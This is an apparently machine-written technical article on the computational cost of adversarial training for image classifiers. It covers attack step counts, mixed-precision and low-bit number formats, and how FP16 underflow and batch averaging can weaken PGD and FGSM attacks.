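# Systems engineering for adversarial training: mixed precision, large batches and distributed attacks

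## Why is adversarial training slow, and which parts can engineering speed up?

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to give the same answer when its input has been changed slightly by an attacker. An ordinary image classifier may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy in which every pixel has changed by an amount too small for a person to notice. An input changed in this way, within a set limit, so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, the training program makes new adversarial examples at every step, using the model's current weights, and the model learns from them. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists uses that include medical image segmentation, autonomous driving and malware detection. The main practical drawback is the amount of computation required, because making the examples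 usually takes several times as much as learning from them.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, outlined a simple explanation for this weakness. They started from a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius, the output rises most when every value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. The increase is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. It grows with $n$, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of attacked handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and 17.9% after adversarial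 training.

### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, and $L$ for the loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is bad. The perturbation $\delta$ is the change to the input, and the condition under the "max" limits the change in each input value to at most $\epsilon$. The inner problem is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most with the current weights. The outer problem is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower this worst-case loss.

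Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so training programs approximate it with gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of full length:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes $K$ shorter steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at each new point, and clips the result whenever it leaves the permitted range:

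$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y))\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps, each 2/255 of the pixel range, within a radius of 8/255.

Once the attack has produced $\delta$, the program trains on $x+\delta$ as it would on any other input. The justification is Danskin's theorem, under which the loss gradient at the worst-case input also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because it requires an exact maximum and a smoother function than most networks provide. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the adversarial loss fell steadily in practice.

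Adversarial training has to run the attack again at every training step because the model's weights keep changing, and an attack aimed at a different set of weights does little harm. This rules out the much faster approach of making one set of adversarial examples in advance and reusing it. When Mądry and colleagues tested their finished CIFAR-10 model on FGSM examples made against a normally trained copy of the same network, it classified 85.6% correctly, almost as many as with unmodified images. It classified only 56.1% correctly when the FGSM examples were made against its own weights.

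### Counting the passes in one training step

In ordinary training, the program draws a batch of training examples and processes them together. It runs the batch through the network to compute the loss (the forward pass), then works back through the layers to compute gradients (the backward pass). It then makes one update, moving each weight against its gradient by an amount proportional to the learning rate. An epoch is one pass over the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes 391 updates at a batch size of 128.

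An ordinary update needs one forward-backward pass. FGSM needs two, one to compute the input gradient that determines the perturbation and one to compute the weight gradients on the perturbed batch. $K$-step PGD needs $K$ passes for the attack and one for the update, or $K+1$ in all, which papers often round to "$K$ times slower". *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) tabulates the same counts for current methods, including three passes for two-step PGD and eleven for ten-step PGD. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to another kind of model, networks that predict how an environment responds to actions.

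Timings in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) provide a check. The paper compares several methods for training the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, using one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card (GPU). One method, "free" adversarial training, gets both the input gradient and the weight gradients from a single backward pass, so its time per epoch can stand in for that of ordinary training.

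| Method | Passes per update | Seconds per epoch | Seconds per epoch, divided by passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" | 1 | 13.08 | 13.1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 25.36 | 12.7 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 104.94 | 13.1 |

Seven-step PGD took 4.1 times as long per epoch as FGSM, close to the ratio of 4 (8 to 2) predicted by the simple count.

An attack step needs only the gradient for the input, so a program can skip the gradients for the weights. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) estimates that a forward pass plus an input-gradient backward pass takes about $4ND$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of text. The usual estimate for a full training pass is $6ND$. By these estimates, an attack step takes two thirds as many operations as a training pass, and seven-step PGD should take 3.4 times as long as FGSM. The measured ratio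 of 4.1 suggests that the code also computed weight gradients during the attack and discarded them.

Other measurements depart from the $K+1$ rule in the cheaper direction. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed PGD training of a small MNIST network on an RTX 3090 and fitted the line

$$T(K) \approx 5.4 + 2.65K \ \text{seconds per epoch.}$$

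Each attack step added about half the time of an ordinary epoch. Training with 40 steps took 110.5 seconds, about 20 times as long as ordinary training, while the $K+1$ rule predicts 41 times. Training time still grows linearly with $K$, but the slope depends on the network and the code, so $K+1$ is best treated as a rough upper estimate.

Adversarial training also tends to increase the computation in each pass, which compounds the effect of the extra passes. Mądry and colleagues found that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification does. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned only to assign every image to the same class. For CIFAR-10 they made their network's layers ten times wider, which increased the computation in each of the eight passes.

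### What engineering can change

A rough formula for the time a training run takes on the clock helps to separate the possible savings:

$$T \approx E \cdot \frac{n}{B} \cdot \big[(K+1)\,t + c\big]$$

$E$ is the number of epochs, $n$ the number of training examples and $B$ the batch size, so $E \cdot n/B$ is the total number of updates. $t$ is the time for one pass over one machine's share of the batch, and $c$ is the time machines spend waiting to exchange results after each update. With one machine, $c$ is zero. In the seven-step PGD run above, one update took about 0.27 seconds, and the attack took seven eighths of that time.

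Half-precision arithmetic, which stores most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, lowers $t$. A cyclic learning rate, which rises to a peak and falls again over a short run, lowers $E$. Adding machines lowers $t$ because each machine processes fewer examples per pass, but it also introduces $c$. In principle, none of these techniques changes the attack, though each may affect how well the attack or the training works.

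Lowering $K$ differs from the other savings because it changes the attack itself. Wong and colleagues reduced $K$ to one and kept most of the robustness by starting FGSM from a random point within the radius. Johnson and Rim removed the inner search and penalised the network along sensitive directions obtained from the forward pass. Their method took 12.7 seconds per epoch, slightly less than three-step PGD. It matched PGD training only against very small perturbations, and at the largest radius in their Euclidean tests it was 15.7 percentage points behind 40-step training.

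A method with faster epochs can lose part of its advantage by needing more of them. Wong and colleagues measured the time each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Seven-step PGD took 10 epochs (17.5 minutes) and FGSM took 15 (6.3 minutes), so FGSM was 4.1 times faster per epoch but 2.8 times faster overall. The original PGD code took 4,966 minutes (about 83 hours) on the same hardware, 284 times as long as their seven-step PGD. It needed about 20 times as many epochs, and each epoch took about 14 times as long. Engineering doesn't account for all of the difference in time per epoch, since the original code also trained a different network.

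The $K$ attack steps on one example must run in sequence, because each starts from the perturbation that the previous one produced, so adding machines does not shorten the sequence. Attacks on different examples, however, hardly depend on one another once the weights are fixed, so they can run in parallel. In data parallelism, each machine holds a full copy of the model, attacks its own share of the batch and computes weight gradients from the resulting examples. The machines then average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. If the total batch size stays the same, the averaged gradient matches the one a single machine would compute, apart from rounding and the effect of layers such as batch normalization, which compute averages over each machine's share.

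At a fixed batch size, adding machines speeds up training only up to a point. A GPU with few examples leaves most of its arithmetic units idle, so $t$ stops falling while $c$ remains. Engineers therefore usually enlarge the batch as they add machines. A larger $B$ means fewer updates per epoch, which changes the course of training and may affect both accuracy and robustness.

Wall-clock time also differs from total GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run. Wong and colleagues trained a classifier for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, in 12.14 hours on four GPUs, or 48.6 GPU-hours. With perfect scaling, eight GPUs would have finished in about six hours and still used 48.6 GPU-hours, and any waiting for communication would have raised that total. A lab that rents its hardware pays for GPU-hours, so it saves money with fewer epochs or faster passes but not by spreading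 the same work over more machines. Researchers who need an answer the same day may care only about wall-clock time.

### How researchers measure robustness

A speedup is worth little if it makes the model weaker, so the comparisons depend on two measurements. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack. The choice of attack matters because an attack can miss adversarial examples, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, all at 8/255.

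Testing with a weak attack can make a network look robust when it has almost no robustness. In experiments by Teymourian and colleagues, networks trained with plain FGSM averaged 69.65% accuracy under FGSM but 0.01% under ten-step PGD. Networks trained with ten-step PGD scored 50.60% on the same PGD test. The failure of the FGSM-trained networks, called catastrophic overfitting, is the main hazard of one-step training.

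Even PGD overstates robustness somewhat. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes: PGD's fixed step size, and a standard loss whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- a second version with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
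- an attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic models and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. It was fairly small for Wong and colleagues' fast FGSM model, from 46.06% to 43.21%.

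Results at different radii are not comparable, even under the same attack. A larger radius permits every change that a smaller one does and more, so a given model's true robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. Wong and colleagues used the same FGSM recipe on ImageNet to train a separate model for each radius, and obtained 43.43% at 2/255 and 30.18% at 4/255, a drop that reflects the harder test rather than worse engineering.

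Robust accuracy also depends on how the perturbation's size is measured. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack and ranks models separately for each kind of limit. On CIFAR-10, models facing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value averaged 53.44% robust accuracy, while those facing a limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation averaged 76.36%. The best model in the 8/255 ranking reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein had measured 44.04% robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' model at the same limit.

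## How much time does half-precision arithmetic save?

Half-precision arithmetic shortens each forward and backward pass. In ImageNet timings by Wong and colleagues, it cut training time by 17% for FGSM training and 26% for "free" adversarial training. These savings are much smaller than the hardware's peak speeds suggest because much of a training run does not get faster.

### Number formats and tensor cores

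A floating-point number consists of a sign bit $s$, some exponent bits and some mantissa bits. Its value is

$$(-1)^s \cdot (1+f) \cdot 2^{E}$$

The exponent bits determine $E$, and the mantissa bits determine the fraction $f$, which lies between 0 and 1. Extra exponent bits widen the format's range, while extra mantissa bits reduce the gap between neighbouring numbers. The two common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, divide their bits differently.

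| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Approximate range of magnitudes | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | $10^{-38}$ to $3 \times 10^{38}$ | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to 65,504 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | $10^{-38}$ to $3 \times 10^{38}$ | 0.008 |

FP16 has a narrow range, so small gradients can be rounded to zero during training, which is called underflow. Zhao, Vogel and colleagues report in *Reducing Underflow in Mixed Precision Training by Gradient Scaling* that gradients can be smaller than $10^{-10}$, which FP16 rounds to zero. BF16 avoids the problem because it has the same range as FP32, but it rounds eight times more coarsely than FP16.

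Most of the speedup comes from tensor cores, circuits on NVIDIA GPUs that multiply small blocks of matrices. They take 16-bit matrices as input and can add up the products in 32 bits, so that a long sum does not lose its small terms. *To FP8 and Back Again* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2024) reports that the H100, a data-centre GPU, has a peak rate for BF16 matrix multiplication of 989.4 trillion operations per second on tensor cores and 133.8 trillion on the ordinary cores. Using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones also halves the data that the GPU moves to and from its memory.

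### Mixed precision inside a PGD training step

Converting everything to FP16 can ruin a training run. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that does most of the arithmetic in FP16 and protects the parts that are sensitive to low precision. The forward and backward passes use FP16 weights, gradients and activations (the outputs of the network's intermediate layers). Long sums, such as the averages in batch normalization, stay in FP32.

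The second part of the method is a master copy of the weights in FP32. A weight can be thousands of times larger than its update, and when the ratio exceeds 2,048, adding the update to an FP16 weight leaves the weight unchanged. The program therefore adds updates to the master copy and rounds the result to FP16 for the next pass. When Narang and colleagues tested this on a Mandarin speech recogniser, updating the FP16 weights directly caused an 80% relative loss of accuracy, while using the master copy matched the accuracy of FP32 training.

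Loss scaling, the third part, protects small gradients from underflow. The program multiplies the loss by a constant $S$ before the backward pass, which by the chain rule makes every gradient $S$ times larger. It then divides the weight gradients by $S$ before the update, so the size of the update does not change. One object detector diverged without loss scaling and matched its FP32 accuracy with $S = 8$. None of the six ImageNet classifiers that Narang and colleagues trained needed loss scaling.

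If $S$ is too large, gradients exceed 65,504 and overflow to infinity. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes how PyTorch, a widely used training library, adjusts $S$ automatically. PyTorch starts $S$ at 65,536. After an overflow, it skips the update and halves $S$, and after 2,000 updates without an overflow, it doubles $S$.

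In adversarial training with $K$-step PGD, the pieces fit together as follows:

1. The program rounds the FP32 master weights to FP16. The weights stay fixed during the attack, so one rounded copy can serve all $K+1$ passes.
2. For each attack step, it runs a forward pass in FP16, multiplies the loss by $S$ and runs a backward pass to get the input gradient. PGD uses only the sign of this gradient, which a positive $S$ does not change, so the program need not divide by $S$.
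3. It moves the perturbation and clips it to the permitted radius. This is a small calculation, and doing it in FP32 costs little.
4. After the last attack step, it runs one more pass on the perturbed input, converts the weight gradients to FP32, divides them by $S$ and updates the master weights.

Loss scaling still matters in the attack steps, because an input gradient that underflows to zero has no sign, so the step leaves that pixel unchanged. Overflow also wastes more computation than in ordinary training, because a skipped update throws away the whole attack that preceded it.

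### Timings on ImageNet

Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on one machine with four GeForce RTX 2080 Ti cards. Their FGSM run had three phases, using images resized to 160 pixels, then 352 pixels, and finally the entire image. "Free" training took 92 epochs, counted as passes through the network, but it used each batch four times in a row, so it went through the dataset only 23 times.

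| Run | Epochs | Minutes per epoch, single precision | Minutes per epoch, mixed precision | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, phase 1 | 6 | 22.65 | 20.07 | 11% |
| FGSM, phase 2 | 6 | 65.97 | 53.39 | 19% |
| FGSM, phase 3 | 3 | 114.45 | 95.93 | 16% |
| "Free" | 92 | 34.04 | 25.28 | 26% |

Mixed precision cut total training time from 14.59 to 12.14 hours for FGSM and from 52.20 to 38.76 hours for "free" training. On four cards, the reduction for "free" training comes to 54 GPU-hours, slightly more than the entire mixed-precision FGSM run used.

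The paper's best-known comparison is between 12 hours for FGSM and about 50 hours for "free" training, a ratio of 4.3, but the FGSM run used mixed precision and the "free" run used single precision. With both methods in single precision, the times are 14.59 and 52.20 hours, and FGSM is 3.6 times faster. With both in mixed precision, they are 12.14 and 38.76 hours, and FGSM is 3.2 times faster. FGSM is much faster either way, mainly because it needed far fewer epochs.

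The settings also differed between datasets. Wong and colleagues used Apex, an NVIDIA add-on for PyTorch that offers several levels of mixed precision. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) summarises these levels. Level O1, which Wong and colleagues chose for ImageNet, keeps the model's weights in FP32 and converts numbers to FP16 for suitable operations. Level O2 converts the weights and data to FP16 and keeps an FP32 master copy of the weights. They chose O2 without loss scaling for CIFAR-10, where underflow caused no trouble and O2 was slightly faster. They published no single-precision timings of their fast CIFAR-10 code, so the paper doesn't show how much of the six-minute CIFAR-10 result is due to mixed precision.

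Wong and colleagues wrote that mixed precision sped up "free" training without hurting its performance, but they did not report robust accuracy separately for the two precisions. The evidence is more direct for ordinary training. Narang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 75.92% accuracy on ImageNet in FP32 and 76.04% in mixed precision. Zhao, Vogel and colleagues ran each setting once and measured 76.49% in FP32 and between 76.03% and 76.22% in FP16, depending on the scaling method. These differences are small and go in both directions, so they could easily come from chance.

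### Why the saving is smaller than the hardware ratio

Half-precision arithmetic on GPUs of the late 2010s was two to eight times as fast as single precision, by Narang and colleagues' account. If a fraction $f$ of the running time becomes $r$ times faster and the rest does not change, then

$$\frac{T_{\text{mixed}}}{T_{\text{single}}} = (1-f) + \frac{f}{r}$$

The FGSM run took 83% of its single-precision time, which gives $f \approx 0.34$ with $r = 2$ and $f \approx 0.19$ with $r = 8$. It is as if only a fifth to a third of the run had benefited from the faster arithmetic. For "free" training, the same calculation gives between 29% and 51%.

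Data loading is one likely reason. Before a GPU can process an image, the computer has to read the file, decode it and resize it, and half precision on the GPU speeds up none of this. The CPU usually prepares the next batch while the GPUs work on the current one, so loading only causes delay when it takes longer than the GPU work. That is most likely with small images, which GPUs process quickly, and phase 1 did have the smallest saving. Slow loading would also help explain why "free" training gained more than FGSM, since "free" training made four passes over each batch it loaded and FGSM made two. Seven-step PGD makes eight passes per batch, so it may gain even more, but Wong and colleagues did not time it on ImageNet.

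Many layers also do too little arithmetic to benefit from tensor cores. Activation functions and batch normalization perform only a few operations on each number they read, so their speed depends on memory bandwidth. Halving the size of the numbers can at best double the speed of these layers. Very small operations gain even less because starting them takes most of their time. Narang and colleagues measured speedups of two to six times on single operations limited by arithmetic or memory bandwidth, and warned that speedups for whole networks would depend on the software.

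Time also goes to converting between formats, updating the master weights in FP32 and exchanging gradients between cards. The last two occur once per update, so they take up a smaller share of the time in a PGD step with eight passes than in an ordinary training step with one.

Mixed precision also saves memory, which can matter as much as the time. Training has to store the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them, and at typical batch sizes they take up most of the memory. Storing them in 16 bits halves the memory they need. The FP32 master copy raises the memory needed for weights by 50% over single-precision training, but Narang and colleagues found that total memory use still fell by roughly half. A PGD attack has little effect on memory use, because the program can discard the activations of one attack step before it starts the next.

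A GPU can therefore hold nearly twice as many examples at once, and the larger batch can raise the final speedup above that measured at a fixed batch size.

### BF16, FP8 and newer formats

Wong and colleagues' cards had no fast support for BF16, which NVIDIA introduced with its next generation of GPUs. BF16 has since become the usual format for large models. Most frameworks for training language models use it by default, as *MOSS* (2025) notes. Wortsman and colleagues attribute the switch to instability in FP16. Every FP16 training run for BLOOM, a large language model, diverged, and training became stable only in BF16. BF16 makes loss scaling unnecessary, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, but training still needs the master copy of the weights. A BF16 weight has only seven mantissa bits, so it can lose any update much smaller than about 0.8% of its size, according to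 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

BF16 has stability problems of its own. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model 188 times in BF16 with different random seeds, and 18 of the runs diverged. None of their 70 runs in TF32, which has the same range as BF16 but three more mantissa bits, diverged.

Developers of large models now also train in 8-bit formats called FP8. One version, E4M3, has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and another, E5M2, has five and two. Loss scaling is not enough with so few bits, because one very large value in a matrix can force the rest into a range where they lose most of their precision. Programs therefore give each small block of numbers its own scale.

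In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) used FP8 arithmetic to train a two-billion-parameter language model on consumer RTX 5090 cards. These cards have a peak FP8 rate twice their BF16 rate, but training throughput was only 1.36 times as high as with BF16. About 72% of the operations ran in FP8, so even at peak speed the gain could not have exceeded $1/(0.28 + 0.72/2) \approx 1.56$. With faster multiplication, memory bandwidth also limited speed more often, and converting numbers to FP8 took extra time. The loss on held-out text was 0.003 to 0.004 higher than with BF16.

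Results on the stability of FP8 training are mixed. The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which FP8 matched 16-bit accuracy in models of up to 175 billion parameters, and other work that found instabilities in long runs. In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues had to redesign the network to run all the matrix multiplications of its main blocks in FP8.

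*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes training a 550-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, while keeping the last 15% of the network and several other sensitive parts in higher precision. The training loss stayed within 0.4% of BF16 on average. Higher precision in some layers seems to be essential. When Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues used NVFP4 for every layer of an eight-billion-parameter model in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), training diverged after about 300 billion tokens.

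No report of adversarial training in FP8 appears to have been published from 2024 to 2026. The closest work, *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), concerns attacks on already trained speech recognisers and compares FP32, FP16 and BF16.

8-bit arithmetic may suit attack steps well. Training a linear layer takes three matrix multiplications, which compute the output, the input gradient and the weight gradient. Wortsman and colleagues ran the first two in 8-bit integers and kept the weight gradient in 16 bits, because it sums over the whole batch and so accumulates more rounding error. This made training 13% to 25% faster than in 16 bits, with almost no loss of accuracy. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradient, so all of its linear-layer multiplications could run in 8 bits under this scheme. Whether the input gradients would keep the right signs is untested.

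## Does low precision weaken the attacks used in training and testing?

Low precision can weaken an attack, mainly when small gradients underflow to zero in FP16. The attack then leaves some or all pixels unchanged, and researchers train or test the model on easier examples than they intended. Scaling the loss or switching to BF16 prevents this with almost no overhead. Some researchers also blame rounding errors for attacks that fail in 32-bit arithmetic, but the evidence for this is weaker.

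### Why input gradients become small

The last layer of a classifier produces one score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For an image of class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

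The weights $p_i$ in the sum are the probabilities of the wrong classes. They add up to $1-p_y$, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. At $p_y = 0.99999$, they add up to only 0.00001.

A model can be very confident without being robust. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change a model's predicted classes, but it pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Croce and Hein showed this with a CIFAR-10 model that had very large logits. Almost every entry of its input gradient was zero, so 100 steps of PGD achieved little. When they divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, the same attack found many more adversarial examples.

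Batching shrinks the gradient further. Programs usually average the loss over the $B$ images in a batch. Unless layers such as batch normalization mix information between images, each image affects only its own term, so its input gradient is $1/B$ of what it would be if the image were processed alone.

In exact arithmetic, neither effect would matter to FGSM or PGD with a per-pixel limit, because these attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry, and $10^{-30}$ has the same sign as $10^{-5}$. The effects matter only when an entry underflows to zero and loses its sign.

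### A worked example in FP16

The smallest positive number in FP16 is $2^{-24}$, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. Anything smaller than half of that, about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, rounds to zero. Suppose one pixel has a gradient of $10^{-5}$ before averaging.

| Loss | Gradient before rounding | Gradient in FP16 | Does the pixel move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, or a sum over the batch | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | Yes |
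| Average over 64 images | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | Yes |
| Average over 256 images | $3.9 \times 10^{-8}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | Yes |
| Average over 512 images | $2.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 | No |
| Average over 512 images, multiplied by 1,024 | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | Yes |

At batch size 256, rounding makes the gradient about 50% too large, but this doesn't affect the attack because the sign is still correct. At 512, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack doesn't change the pixel. Multiplying the loss by 1,024 before the backward pass restores the sign. Scaling the loss by $S$ and averaging it over $B$ images multiplies each image's gradient by $S/B$, so summing the loss has the same effect as averaging it with $S = B$.

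Losing the gradient for one pixel usually weakens an attack only slightly. For a small sign step, the loss rises by about $\epsilon \sum_k |g_k|$, where $g_k$ is the gradient for pixel value $k$, so the entries that underflow first are also those that contribute least. Losing the gradient for a whole image is much worse, and it can happen at the last layer, where the backward pass begins. Mixed-precision programs usually compute the softmax in FP32 and convert the result to FP16 for the layers below. With an average over 512 images, the gradient for the correct class's logit has size $(1-p_y)/512$, which rounds to zero when $1-p_y$ is below $2^{-16}$. An image that the model classifies with more than 99.9985% confidence then gets no gradient. More attack steps don't help, because PGD stays at its starting point and keeps computing the same zero gradient.

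Automatic loss scaling usually takes only a few lines of code to enable, as *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes, but the best scale depends on the network. Narang and colleagues found that one object detector needed gradients between $2^{-27}$ and $2^{-24}$ to train properly, while gradients below $2^{-27}$ made no difference. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, every gradient in a network's first layer was zero in FP16 without scaling. PyTorch's initial scale of 65,536 ($2^{16}$) still left 35.9% of them at zero, and some stayed zero until the scale reached $2^{28}$.

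BF16 has a wider range than FP16, so a gradient of $10^{-5}$ would stay nonzero after averaging over any batch that a computer could hold. BF16 also rounds more coarsely. Rounding can't change the sign of a single number, but a gradient entry is the sum of many products, and if these nearly cancel, rounding errors can give the sum the wrong sign.

With several GPUs, each GPU usually averages the attack loss over only its own images, so the relevant batch size is the number of images per GPU. In the example, eight GPUs with 64 images each keep the gradient, while a single GPU with all 512 loses it. If the program instead divides the loss by the total batch size on every GPU, the gradient is lost on eight GPUs too.

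### Batch size and attack strength in 32-bit arithmetic

Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, measured how batch size affects the strength of attacks. They attacked four standard ImageNet classifiers (InceptionV3, Xception, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) with images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set with ten images for each of 1,000 classes. They used two attacks:

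- the fast gradient method (FGM), a one-step attack that includes FGSM as a special case;
- PGD with 32 steps.

They ran each attack under two separate limits, 8/256 on the change to each pixel value and 0.5 on the Euclidean (L2) length of the whole perturbation. Under the L2 limit, an attack step divides the gradient by its length instead of taking the signs of its entries. Batch sizes ranged from 1 to 128 in powers of two. For each size, they tried averaged and summed losses in both 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and they averaged the results of five runs.

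With the averaged loss, which is the default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, larger batches made the attacks less successful against all four networks. The success rate fell most for L2 PGD against InceptionV3, from 94.54% with single images to 85.47% with batches of 128. The effect was smaller under the per-pixel limit, and also for ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Summing the loss instead of averaging it removed the effect.

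Redgrave and Crum attribute the drop to vanishing gradients, but dividing by 128 should do almost no harm in 32-bit arithmetic. Because 128 is $2^7$, dividing a binary floating-point number by it lowers the exponent by seven and leaves the mantissa unchanged. The result is exact unless the number was below about $10^{-36}$. The rest of the backward pass shrinks by the same factor, and the attack removes that factor when it takes signs or divides by the gradient's length.

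A small constant in the attack code could explain the L2 result. Many attack programs set a minimum for the gradient's length to avoid dividing by zero. *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils*, from the French research institute IRT SystemX, sets a minimum of $10^{-12}$ for the squared length, or $10^{-6}$ for the length itself. When the gradient is shorter than this, the L2 step is shorter than intended. A gradient of length $10^{-5}$ gives a full step when the program attacks one image at a time. If the loss is averaged over 128 images, the gradient's length falls to $7.8 \times 10^{-8}$, and the step is only 7.8% of its intended length. Summing the loss instead of averaging it would restore the full step.

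Such a constant would also explain why the drop is larger under the L2 limit, since the same code uses no minimum for sign steps. It wouldn't explain the smaller drop under the per-pixel limit. Redgrave and Crum's paper doesn't mention such a constant, and their formula for the L2 step has none, so this remains a conjecture. Recording the step lengths and the share of zero gradients at each batch size would test it.

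Their 16-bit runs also suggest a problem with the gradient's scale. Attacks in 16 bits were weaker than those in 32 bits at every batch size when both used the same kind of loss. But at large batch sizes, 16-bit attacks with a summed loss were often stronger than 32-bit attacks with an averaged loss. The 32-bit format has finer precision and a wider range, so a 32-bit attack that used only the gradient's direction should not have been weaker.

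L2 attacks need special care in FP16 because computing a length involves squaring. The square of any entry below about $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$ rounds to zero, even when FP16 can represent the entry itself. A constant of $10^{-12}$, added to prevent division by zero, also rounds to zero in FP16, so the program may still divide by zero. Computing the length in FP32 solves both problems.

Some attack code already computes a separate loss for each image instead of averaging, such as the momentum iterative attack in version 2.1.0 of CleverHans, a widely used attack library. The attack then divides each image's gradient by the average size of its entries, so the gradient's original scale doesn't matter unless the gradient is extremely small.

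Redgrave and Crum warn that averaging the loss could weaken adversarial training, and that switching to a summed loss would require new settings for the weight updates, though they trained no robust models. PGD training can avoid the new settings because it already runs separate passes for the attack and the weight update. It can sum the loss in the attack passes and average it in the final pass, with the learning rate unchanged. "Free" training gets both gradients from one backward pass, so with a summed loss it would have to divide the weight gradients by the batch size afterwards.

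### Loss functions that rescale the logits

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, argue that floating-point errors are a fundamental reason why PGD overestimates robustness. The softmax computes $e^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the largest and second-largest logits. This term underflows when $\Delta$ exceeds 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision or 744.44 in double precision. The gradient is then zero for a correctly classified image, and the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy.

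Few robust models have gaps this large. Yu and Xu plotted the gap $\Delta$ for three defended CIFAR-10 models. It stayed below 10 for a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, and below about 1 for a model with hypersphere embedding, which keeps the logits small. Only the third model, defended with neural level sets, had gaps in the thousands. Croce and Hein had found that almost all gradients were zero on this same model.

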